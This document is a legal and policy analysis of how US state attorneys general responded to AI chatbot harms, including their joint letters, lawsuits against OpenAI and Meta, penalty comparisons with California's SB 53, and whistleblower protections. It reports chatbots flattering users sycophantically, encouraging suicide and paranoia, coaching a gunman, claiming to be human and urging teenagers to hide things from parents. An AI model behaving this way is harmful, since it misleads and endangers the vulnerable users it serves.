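Meta changed the rules before the attorneys general wrote about them. After Reuters sent it questions in early August, the company removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children, which its spokesman, Andy Stone, called "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." Meta kept other passages that Reuters had asked about and would not release the revised rules. Senator Markey's office complained that Meta had revised nothing until the Reuters report made the rules public. This is slightly inaccurate, because Meta removed the passages before the article was published.

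Many of the AGs had already written to Meta in May 2025 about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexual content. Three months later, the rule allowing romantic conversations with children was still in force. The AGs could cite things that chatbots had said, which a company can blame on a malfunction, while Reuters had the written rule and the names of the departments that had approved it. Meta may have made other changes after the May letter, but on this rule a journalist with an internal document achieved more than the AGs had.

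### The August letter

On August 25 the Attorneys General of 44 jurisdictions (2025) wrote to the chief executives of Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI. They also addressed Chai AI, Character Technologies, Luka, Nomi AI and Replika, all from the companion chatbot market. Quartz reported that the signatories came from 42 states and two territories. Bonta was among them.

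The attorneys general wrote that they were "uniformly revolted" by Meta's apparent disregard for children. They promised to use "every facet of our authority" and admitted that government had acted too slowly on social media. The letter ends with a threat: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

The letter was angry in tone but had little legal content. The attorneys general suggested that some of the chatbots' conduct might be criminal and that companies have a legal obligation to children as consumers, but they cited no statute, set no deadline and asked for no documents.

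The AGs also seem to have relied on the news story. Their letter presents the words "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as a quotation from Meta's internal documents. The wording matches Horwitz's summary of the passages that Meta removed, so the AGs had probably read the article but not the rulebook. An investigative subpoena could have produced the rulebook, along with emails from the people who approved it.

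### The December letter

State attorneys general (2025) sent the second letter, dated December 9, to the same 13 companies, but addressed it to their lawyers instead of their chief executives. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

Its main subject was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to seek approval by flattering users or agreeing with them. The AGs also objected to "delusional" outputs, their term for false or misleading ones, including a chatbot's claims to be a real person. They blamed sycophancy partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that score well. Since people tend to prefer agreement, the model learns to agree.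 The AGs cited a May 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could raise safety concerns.

The attorneys general linked chatbots to six deaths, as well as to poisonings and hospital stays for psychosis. Their evidence came from news stories, lawsuits, academic papers, an advocacy group's findings and complaints to their own offices, and none of it required a source inside a company.

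This time the AGs named laws, listing state duties to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. They added that many states make it a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime or to coerce a person into suicide, and that nobody may give mental health advice without a license. Maryland and Vermont had statutes on the design of online services for children. Nearly all of these laws concern what a product does to its users, so they would help little in the invented case, where the chief executive is the model's only user.

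The AGs asked the companies to commit to 16 safeguards. Among other things, they wanted each company to:

- test its models for harmful sycophancy before release, and publish the results
- show a permanent warning on the screen where users type
- recall a chatbot if it could not stop dangerous outputs
- separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, and name the executives responsible for safety
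- submit its models to independent audits that state and federal regulators could review
- let outside researchers evaluate models before release and publish without the company's approval
- notify users who had seen potentially harmful outputs.

The request for audits went beyond SB 53, since California's legislators had dropped their own audit requirement a few months earlier.

In one of the 16 safeguards, the AGs asked for "reporting channels and protections for employees or contractors who raise concerns" about sycophancy and delusions. This request was broader than SB 53 because it covered contractors, but its subject was much narrower, so it would not help an employee worried about a chief executive's secret use of a model. Oddly, the first detail under this safeguard was about channels for *users'* complaints, and the second asked companies to simplify protections that already existed.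 The AGs did not invite employees to bring their concerns to an attorney general.

The companies had until January 16, 2026 to confirm that they would adopt the safeguards. The attorneys general also asked them to arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

Fourteen of the 56 attorneys general did not sign the letter, though Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, called it the consensus of "nearly every attorney general," according to the news site Inside Investigator. Nine states that had signed the August letter did not sign this one, including California and two of the four states that had led the August letter, Tennessee and North Carolina. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had just negotiated safety terms with OpenAI over its restructuring, so he may have preferred to deal with the company directly.

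### What the companies changed

The AGs asked for replies by email, so a company could agree, negotiate or refuse without the public finding out. Replika did respond publicly to the first letter, telling 404 Media that it shared the AGs' commitment to protecting children and had designed its product for adults only. It listed the age checks and filters it already used but made no new commitments.

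OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened that state's lawsuit against the company. The AGs had sent their letter weeks earlier, on August 25. The next day, the parents of Adam Raine, who had killed himself at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Their lawsuit was probably the greater pressure, because it was about OpenAI's own product and a child who had died, while the AGs had written mostly about Meta.

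Florida objects that OpenAI's parental controls work only if a family chooses to link a child's account to a parent's, that the company alerts parents only in "limited situations," and that parents cannot see what their child has told the chatbot.

By June 2026 OpenAI was also pointing to age-prediction software and a ban on advertising aimed at children, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). Age prediction fits the AGs' request that chatbots adapt conversations to a child's age. The quoted statement does not mention audits, recalls or notices to users. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI did not give dates for its protections for minors and people in distress, which makes it harder to attribute them to the December letter.

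Other companies acted under several pressures at once. Meta announced on August 29, 2025, that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of suicide with teenagers. The AGs had written four days earlier, but senators had been demanding answers since the Reuters story. Character Technologies barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, after several families had sued it and the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots.

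In January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI about sexual images that people had made with Grok. The company had announced new restrictions about a week earlier, when California and several foreign governments were already investigating.

In each case, a company acted soon after bad publicity or a lawsuit, and a joint letter arrived around the same time or later. The letters may have contributed, particularly at Meta, but none of the changes clearly depended on them.

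### Florida's lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, signed both 2025 letters, and on June 1, 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. By then, Uthmeier was already running a criminal investigation into OpenAI's role in an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people and injured six. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman when the student union was busy and, minutes before the attack, how to operate his gun. Because of the shooting, Uthmeier would quite possibly have sued even without the letters.

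The complaint's account of OpenAI's own staff is the part most relevant to an employee considering warning an AG. Florida alleges that in 2024 the company moved up the release of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, and gave its safety staff one week for tests that required months. Florida also alleges that Altman personally overruled them when they asked for more time. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said.

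The state also says OpenAI broke its pledge to give 20 percent of its computing power to a team that would study how to keep very capable AI from turning against people. The team got 1 or 2 percent, and one of its researchers said that most of it was on the company's oldest equipment. Jan Leike, who led the team, wrote to the board that OpenAI had been "going off the rails on its mission."

Another allegation somewhat resembles the invented case, in that a chief executive bypassed an internal safety rule without the knowledge of the people who were supposed to oversee him. Florida says that in December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. The board asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them.

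Florida appears to have gathered all of this without a confidential informant. It cites a *New Yorker* article based on interviews with more than one hundred people, testimony in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, an open letter from former employees, and posts and podcasts. Much of the material is secondhand because the insiders had given their accounts to journalists, a court or the public, in some cases two years before the state collected them. Except for OpenAI's own public statements, Florida makes its allegations "upon information and belief." A witness who had attended the meetings, or an employee with the test records, could strengthen the case considerably.

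Florida uses these accounts mainly to show what OpenAI and Altman knew. Under the state's consumer protection law, a court can impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but only if the violation was willful, meaning the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Warnings from safety staff are good evidence of that, and they also support the claim of gross negligence. The state also argues that OpenAI could have made a safer product by listening to its own scientists. Florida has sued Altman personally as well, which California could not do under SB 53's penalty section.

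But the warnings support claims about injuries to ChatGPT's users and their victims. If GPT-4o had hurt nobody, a rushed week of testing would be a much weaker basis for a lawsuit. The hypothetical employee can show what the chief executive knew, but cannot point to anyone the secret use has harmed.

### How many states joined the June investigation

New York's attorney general served the joint investigation's subpoena on OpenAI on June 12, 2026, four days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares. According to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of state attorneys general, WSJ reports* (2026), a source expected the sale as early as September, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

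It is doubtful that 42 AGs were behind the investigation, as headlines soon reported. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and the passage quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) refers only to "a coalition of state attorneys general." Reuters gave no number in its summary of the *Journal*'s story, and neither does the opening of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Condon, writing for the Associated Press on June 13, referred to "several states." The AP had emailed a dozen AGs that day for details, and none had replied.

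The Next Web published the figure of 42 states on the same day without citing a source, and reported that OpenAI had declined to identify the states involved. Two days later, *C'est inédit dans l'IA* (2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, reported an investigation by 42 American states.

The number 42 could easily have come from somewhere else. Forty-two attorneys general signed the December letter, attorneys general from 42 states signed the August letter, and 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. The December letter is the most likely source, because the subpoena also covered sycophancy. If so, "42 states" is wrong even as a description of the letter, because its signatories represented 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

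The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) also counts as states the two territories that signed the August letter. The Next Web may have had a source it didn't mention, but until the AGs publish a list, it is safer to say that New York and several other states are investigating.

The correction weakens one argument for coalitions. If the threat to OpenAI's share sale came from the number of states involved, nobody outside the investigation knows how large that threat was. The company would have to take a subpoena from New York seriously however many other states joined.

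Of the later steps, this investigation is the most likely to have resulted from the December letter. The subpoena covered minors, seniors, sycophancy and the ways OpenAI keeps users engaged, all of which the AGs had raised in December. It also covered new subjects, such as advertising. It came almost five months after the deadline for replies, long enough for staff to read the answers and decide they needed documents.

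The evidence for a link is still circumstantial. New York signed the December letter but did not lead it, and the companies were to send their replies to Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The AGs have not explained why they opened the investigation. New York may have been responding to the same deaths that led the AGs to write.

### From the hack to the October lawsuits

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 prompted 15 AGs to send one company a joint letter about it that August. The 2025 letters had gone to the whole industry and addressed a general danger. Kansas and Texas signed the 2026 letter after signing neither of the 2025 letters.

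The letter's demand about whistleblowers was also broader than the one in December. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, it covered reports of any unlawful or harmful conduct, which would include an employee's report that a chief executive had misused a model. Fifteen Republican AGs, including those of Texas and Florida, had publicly told an AI company to leave its whistleblowers alone, which might encourage an employee who was deciding whether to approach one of their offices.

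Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents.

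OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. It said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on the chatbot, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. These figures may well be right, but they give little information about the teenagers the states are most worried about, the small number who spend hours a day confiding in the chatbot.

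The allegations overlap heavily with the December letter, in which the AGs also complained of flattery, encouragement of suicide and secrets from parents. But Meta's $18 billion settlement, agreed seven weeks before the new cases, gave the states a more recent reason to sue. An AG could now tell skeptical colleagues that this kind of case had forced one of the world's largest companies to pay and to change its products. Levy presents the new cases as part of the same wave of lawsuits over social media and chatbots.

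### Which of the signatories sued

The states that sued in October were no more likely than others to have signed one of the 2025 letters, which suggests that signing did not commit AGs to further action.

| State that sued on October 14 | Signed in August 2025 | Signed in December 2025 | Signed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Yes | No | No |
| Arkansas | Yes | Yes | No |
| Idaho | Yes | Yes | Yes |
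| Iowa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kansas | No | No | Yes |
| Montana | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nebraska | Yes | No | Yes |
| West Virginia | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Share of these eight** | 75% | 63% | 63% |
| **Share of all 50 states** | 84% | 76% | 30% |

The eight states were slightly less likely than average to have signed either of the 2025 letters, but about twice as likely as average to have signed the August 2026 letter about the hack. Eight states are too few to prove much, and politics explains some of the pattern, since only Republicans signed the August 2026 letter and seven of the eight states have Republican AGs. Most of the AGs who warned the industry in 2025 had not sued OpenAI by the end of October 2026. Many of them may have done nothing beyond signing a letter, unless they joined the investigation with New York without announcing it.

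Arizona comes closest to being an exception. Attorney General Kris Mayes, a Democrat, said in August 2025 that the AGs would hold companies accountable if they did not protect young users, and she sued OpenAI almost fourteen months later. But she had not signed the December letter, which was much closer to the subject of her lawsuit.

The letters could still be useful in court, whatever part they played in the decision to sue. A state that has to prove willfulness can show that 42 AGs warned OpenAI about sycophancy in December 2025, and that the company knew of the danger from then on. The letters may add little, though, because OpenAI had already said much the same itself. In April 2025 it admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." Florida quotes that admission in its complaint, along with a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that its models might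 give advice on committing crimes.

So the letters mostly prove that the company knew about a danger it had already described in public. When a company conceals misconduct, AGs cannot write a warning letter about access logs they have never heard of, and the company will not publish an admission. A state would need someone like the hypothetical employee to show who knew about the secret use and when.

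## How coalition penalties and court orders compare with California's cap

Suppose the hypothetical employee supplies that proof, and a California court finds three violations of SB 53: the chief executive used the model before its risk review, he switched off its safeguards, and the company falsely said it was following its framework. Each violation can cost the company up to $1 million, so it would owe at most $3 million.

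A $3 million penalty would be about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, which has revenue just above $500 million. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. For a company of that size, $3 million is about 0.006 percent of a year's revenue, or half an hour's worth. California would have to prove 500 violations, at the maximum of $1 million each, for the penalty to reach 1 percent.

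California's legislators had earlier passed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that needed $200 million of computing, the company could have owed up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for the next.

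### How courts count violations

Many consumer protection laws cap the penalty per violation much lower than SB 53 does. California's UCL allows up to $2,500, New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act $5,000, and Florida's law $10,000 if the violation was willful. Illinois allows $50,000 per violation if the company intended to defraud people, and otherwise $50,000 per defendant.

Total penalties under these laws can still be far larger, because a judge may count a separate violation for every person who could have seen a false statement. SB 53 appears to penalize a company for making the statement, regardless of how many people read it.

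The table below applies the four laws to the invented company's claim that it follows its framework. It assumes that the claim stayed on the company's website for 180 days, that 1 percent of each state's residents read it, and that each state proved everything its law requires, including, in Illinois, intent to defraud. Populations come from the 2020 census.

| State | Limit per violation | One violation for the statement | One for each day | One for each reader |
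|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $2,500 | $2,500 | $450,000 | $988 million |
| Florida | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1.8 million | $2.15 billion |
| Illinois | $50,000 | $50,000 | $9 million | $6.41 billion |
| New Mexico | $5,000 | $5,000 | $900,000 | $106 million |
| **All four** | | **$67,500** | **$12.15 million** | **$9.65 billion** |

If each judge counted one violation, the four states together would collect less than 7 percent of what SB 53 allows California to seek for the same false statement. They could collect almost ten thousand times as much if each judge counted each reader as a violation. The method of counting matters far more than the number of states, and California can argue for counting readers on its own. At $2,500 per reader, it would need only 400 readers to reach $1 million.

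One percent is probably too high, since few people read a lab's framework. A state could count many more violations for a product with many users. PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint against OpenAI says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one willful violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, or a fifth of OpenAI's annual revenue.

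### Why companies pay less than the maximum

New Mexico recently tried counting people on a very large scale in a case against Meta. The state sued in 2021 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm harvested data from millions of Facebook users. In September 2026, jurors found that the company and its leaders had made 26 misleading statements about data practices, misinformation and hate speech between 2010 and 2021, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026).

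The jurors multiplied the statements by their potential audience in New Mexico to get more than 43 million violations, according to Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*. That is about 1.7 million people per statement. In 2020, New Mexico had 2.1 million residents and 1.4 million active Facebook users.

At $5,000 each, the violations came to $219.5 billion, more than Meta's 2025 revenue. On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew ruled that they justified the full amount, then reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Mathew also found that Facebook had continued making promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them. An insider at an AI lab could supply this kind of evidence, which might not add to the number of violations but could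 persuade a judge to set a higher penalty for each one.

Even the reduced penalty may not survive appeal. Peter Ormerod, a law professor, told Knauth and Novak Jones that its weakest point is that the court counted violations without proof that any particular person saw the statements or relied on them. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, suspected that the court counted the same person more than once.

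Meta also relies on constitutional protections against excessive fines. It had asked Mathew to award no more than $3.45 billion. In court papers quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026), it argued that the sum the state wanted would make legitimate businesses "flee New Mexico in droves." But Daryl Lim, also a law professor, thought the penalty's size would not be enough to overturn it, because New Mexico's law allows a penalty for each willful violation.

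If an appeals court cut the penalty by 99 percent, Meta would still owe $250 million, or 250 times SB 53's cap. Until Meta pays, interest at 15 percent a year adds roughly $10.3 million a day, about ten times the cap.

California has also won a large UCL judgment, on a scale that is easier to defend. In 2020 a San Diego judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. He counted about 275,000 violations of the UCL and the state's false advertising law, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million because the state had not proved what the company's representatives said in certain conversations with doctors. Testimony from someone present at those conversations might have preserved some of the $42 million.

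Settlements are usually smaller than judgments. The company pays to avoid the risk of a disastrous verdict, and the state accepts less to avoid losing or waiting through an appeal. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has said that Meta's appeal could take three or four years. Both sides therefore bargain over what an appeals court would probably let stand, and a theoretical maximum in the billions has little influence on the settlement amount.

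### What coalitions have collected

Coalitions of state attorneys general settled each of the following privacy cases. The table counts the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as states where they took part, and compares each payment with the company's revenue in the year of the settlement.

| Settlement | States | Total | Average per state | Share of annual revenue | Main changes required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
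| Google Street View (2013) | 39 | $7 million | $179,000 | 0.01% | Train staff in privacy, destroy the collected data, teach the public to secure wireless networks |
| Uber data breach (2018) | 51 | $148 million | $2.9 million | 1.3% | Hire an outside security assessor, create a program for employees' ethics concerns |
| Equifax data breach (2019) | 50 | $175 million | $3.5 million | 5% | Reorganize the security team, control access better, log and test systems |
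| Google location tracking (2022) | 40 | $391.5 million | $9.8 million | 0.14% | Explain tracking clearly, delete most location data automatically, report on compliance |

All four totals exceed $3 million, but in the Street View case the average state received less than SB 53's cap. Google's projected revenue that year was almost $7 million an hour, according to JURIST's *Google agrees to $7 million settlement for Street View privacy infractions* (2013), so the settlement equaled about an hour's revenue. Connecticut led a two-year investigation and received $520,823, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces $7 Million Multistate Settlement With Google Over Street View*. That amount may not have covered the cost of the investigation.

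The averages also hide large differences between states. California received $26 million of Uber's payment (Los Angeles Times, *Uber to pay $148 million in settlement over 2016 data breach*, 2018), while Nebraska received less than $700,000 (Nebraska Attorney General, *Attorney General Peterson Reaches $148 Million Settlement with Uber Over Data Breach*, 2018). Equifax paid more than $18.7 million to California (YubaNet) and nearly $2 million to Minnesota.

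Minnesota collected less than a dollar for each of the more than two million Minnesotans whose data was exposed in Equifax's breach, while New Mexico's judge awarded about $570 per violation. Equifax also agreed to pay up to $425 million into a fund for consumers. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison and 49 other AGs secure settlement from Equifax* (2019) explains that this fund was connected to settlements with federal agencies and class action lawyers, so the states weren't solely responsible for it.

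Uber's case is the closest of these to the invented one, because the misconduct was secret and involved the company's top executives. Hackers stole the names and contact details of 57 million riders and drivers in 2016. Uber's top executives then directed a cover-up in which the company paid the hackers $100,000 for a nondisclosure agreement, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber* (2018). Uber admitted the breach in November 2017 and settled with every state and the District of Columbia ten months later.

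Ten months is fast for a coalition of that size, but the case was unusually simple. Uber had a legal duty to report the breach and had obviously waited too long. Its new chief executive was also preparing to take the company public in 2019 and wanted to distance it from his predecessor. An AI company in the same position might settle just as quickly, but one whose founder is both the chief executive and the person under investigation would probably fight harder.

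If coalitions took the same shares of revenue from a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would pay about $6 million at the Street View rate, $650 million at the Uber rate and $2.5 billion at the Equifax rate. The lowest figure is only twice what California could get under SB 53 for the three violations. The two higher figures are based on cases with tens of millions of victims, so they are a poor guide to a case without victims.

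### One state against forty

A coalition formed mainly to collect a larger sum has to compete with states that have done better alone. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years for running facial recognition software on photographs without people's consent. The Texas Attorney General said the sum dwarfed the roughly $390 million that 40 states had obtained from Google in 2022. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion.

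The location-tracking cases allow the fairest comparison, because several states made similar claims against Google separately. The coalition collected about $1.70 for each resident of its 40 states. CPO Magazine's *Google Agrees to $391 Million Payment To Settle Multi-State Location Tracking Lawsuit* reports that Arizona had settled on its own for $85 million. That is about $12 per resident. California also stayed out of the coalition and settled for $93 million in 2023, or about $2.35 per resident.

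Texas got about $47 per resident, but for more than location tracking. Its deal also covered private browsing and biometric data, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), the law firm that represented the state.

The gap was much larger for the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In August 2026, forty-six states and two territories agreed to share about $459.3 million for claims arising from it. Kint (2026) found the agreement in an exhibit to that month's child-safety settlement and described it in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*. New Mexico's judgment two months later was 54 times their combined payments, so the state would still collect more than all of them together if appeals courts cut it by 98 percent.

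Kint points out another drawback of the coalition's deal, in which the states released Meta from claims over the scandal, including future claims based on facts that nobody yet knows. If a former employee came forward next year with new documents about Cambridge Analytica, those states could probably do nothing with them. AGs who settle with an AI lab based on one insider's report should refuse a release this broad, because the first insider may have seen only a small part of the misconduct.

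Texas had advantages that may explain its results better than its independence does. It sued Meta under a state biometric data law that it had never used before and that allows up to $25,000 per violation. A coalition usually builds its case on claims that most members share, so it might have given this claim little attention. Texas also hired private firms to do much of the work. Its contracts with Norton Rose Fulbright for the Google litigation set the fee at the lesser of a multiple of the firm's hourly billing and 10 to 27 percent of the recovery. The Texas Tribune's *Ken Paxton says Google will pay Texas $1.4 billion* (2025) calculated that the percentage could reach $371 million, which would still have left Texas about $1 billion.

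This approach can work even when a state's legal position doesn't look strong. Google had won lower-court rulings in both Texas cases earlier in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (2025), but it still paid. Perhaps it thought the rulings might be overturned, or that a Texas jury was too great a risk.

People remember the Texas and New Mexico cases because the states won. A state that sues alone and loses gets nothing, and comparisons of penalties leave its case out. The risk of getting nothing is a good reason for small states to join coalitions.

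California is better able to take the risk of suing alone. Johnson & Johnson settled the pelvic mesh claims of 41 other states and the District of Columbia for about $117 million in total, while California's judgment was $302 million after appeal. If money is the only consideration, the evidence favors California suing by itself.

However, Google said that its settlement with Texas did not require it to change any products, and that it had long since changed the policies in question. The 40 states collected less than a third as much but obtained changes, which the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches historic settlement with Google over location-tracking practices* (2022) lists. Google had to show users more information whenever they turned a location setting on or off, and make important facts about tracking impossible to miss. It also accepted limits on how it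 used and stored some location data.

### What a court order adds

A penalty of any size would leave the chief executive free to use the next unreleased model as he did the last one, and a company with enough revenue could treat even a large fine as the cost of letting him. A court order can require the company to act in specified ways from now on.

SB 53 doesn't authorize such an order against a company that breaks its framework, but it does authorize one to protect employees. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. The Act could therefore protect the employee's job while the conduct they reported continued.

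To stop the conduct, California would need a settlement or an order under the UCL, like those it seeks in *People v. OpenAI*.

Uber had to hire an outside expert to assess its data security regularly, and it had to make the improvements the expert recommended. At an AI lab, such an expert could check the access logs every few months, which no AG's office has the staff to do. New Mexico also wants an independent monitor at Meta, but Mathew has postponed his decision until he receives further arguments.

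Monitors can miss a great deal. After a privacy case in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy program every two years. The firm found the program effective in 2017, after Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data and before the public learned how much. An assessor who mainly reads a company's policies and interviews its managers could easily overlook a chief executive who evades both, so the order would have to give the monitor direct access to the logs.

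**Duties to disclose.** Google agreed in 2022 to file annual compliance reports for four years, according to Courthouse News, and Uber's settlement was meant to ensure that it promptly told the states about future security incidents. A similar order could require an AI lab to tell the attorney general whenever someone removes a model's safeguards outside an approved test. An employee who noticed a violation would then have less reason to risk their career by reporting it, because the company would already have to report it.

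Uber also had to set up a program for employees to raise ethics concerns about anyone else at the company. SB 53 already requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, though only to covered employees. The company must share reports from this channel with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer accused in them. That exception would cover the invented chief executive, but it only removes the duty to tell him about the report, while a court order could forbid anyone from telling him.

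**Bans on a practice.** In the Street View case, Google promised not to collect more data of this kind from its cars without notice and consent. A ban can cost a company much more than a fine. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so an order that stopped all its sales for one day could cost it 137 times the SB 53 cap. A judge is unlikely to order that over one executive's secret use of a model, but might delay the model's release until an independent reviewer had completed the risk review. The company would care much more about that delay than about $3 million.

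The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, so Facebook paid no penalty when it accepted the order in 2012. But the order exposed Facebook to fines for later violations. In 2019 the agency accused it of breaking the order, and Facebook paid $5 billion.

California's penalties for breach are much smaller. A company that intentionally violates an injunction under the UCL owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Ignoring an order for a year would cost up to about $2.2 million, which is less than half an hour's revenue for the largest company. If California settles with an AI lab, it should write much larger payments for breach into the consent judgment.

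A judge can also punish people directly. An executive who knows about an injunction against the company and deliberately defies it risks being held in contempt, which in California can mean up to five days in jail for each act. That is a short sentence, but the executive would serve it personally, whereas shareholders can end up bearing a fine against the company.

A coalition can make an order more likely to last. Uber's settlement was a separate consent judgment in each state, so any of 51 AGs could go to court if the company violated its terms. Google's promises about Street View were weaker because the company made them in an "assurance of voluntary compliance," an agreement with the AGs in place of a court judgment. If California alone obtained an order against an AI lab, enforcing it would depend on a single office, and a later attorney general might have other priorities.

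## Whether other states could receive the report and have a law that fits it

An AG usually can't enforce a court order unless their state was part of the case that produced it. Another state could join a case over the chief executive's secret use of the model only if it learned what the employee knows and the company had broken one of that state's own laws.

### Whom the employee can tell

SB 53 protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the late amendments that narrowed this group also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Under the California Legislature's text, a company may not punish such an employee for reporting a violation of the Act, or a catastrophic danger, to:

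- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

In a California statute, "the Attorney General" means California's attorney general. If the hypothetical employee wrote to New York's attorney general instead, SB 53 would not bar the company from firing them for it.

The employee would give up a favorable burden of proof by doing that. In a lawsuit over a report that SB 53 covers, the employee need only show that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The employee may have to sue personally, because the bill did not clearly say which state body should enforce these protections, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025)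 points out.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is more promising for a report to another state. It covers employees in any job. The text in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" and does not say that the agency must be in California. New York's AG runs a law enforcement agency in the ordinary sense, and a California appeals court has read the section literally before. According to JD Supra, the court rejected an employer's argument that the section covered only reports about wrongdoing by a business and so did not protect an employee who had reported the theft of her ring. But that case did not involve other states. The invented company could argue that legislators meant agencies with the power to enforce the law in question, and New York cannot enforce SB 53.

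Section 1102.5 also requires the employee to suspect a violation of the law, while SB 53 covers a report of serious danger even if nobody has broken a rule. California's working group on AI policy had warned that "actions that may clearly pose a risk and violate company policies" might be legal. The hypothetical employee has good grounds to suspect a violation, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own framework.

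Trade secrets are a bigger problem. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee for disclosing trade secrets, and the company would argue that its logs and messages about an unreleased model contain many. SB 53's protections have no such exception. The employee could therefore send a document safely to California's AG but lose their job for sending the same document to New York's.

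The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 bars a company from suing someone under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, if the person does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The official can be in any state, and an employee can make the disclosure through a lawyer. But the Act does not clearly prevent the company from firing the employee, and it does not excuse anyone who obtained the documents by breaking into a system.

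The employee has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement that covers more than trade secrets. SB 53 bars a company from making a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. So whether the agreement could stop a report to New York again depends on how a judge reads "a government or law enforcement agency" in that section.

Frances Haugen's lawyer gave her documents directly to several states, but she had already left Facebook, so the company could no longer fire her. An employee who wants to stay could reach the states indirectly by reporting to the Federal Trade Commission, which SB 53 allows as a "federal authority." If the commission takes an interest in the case, it is allowed to share its investigative files with state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential.

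### How California could pass the evidence on

California's AG may forward a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies." The last phrase probably doesn't include other states' AGs, because California's statutes normally use "state agencies" to mean California's own, and legislators who wanted to include other states could have said so. New York's legislators used broader words in their frontier AI law, which lets a state office send companies' incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities."

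SB 53 does not expressly forbid California's AG from sending a report elsewhere, but it requires the AG to "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security first. A cautious office would probably not forward a report in a doubtful case, because a mistake could expose the employee.

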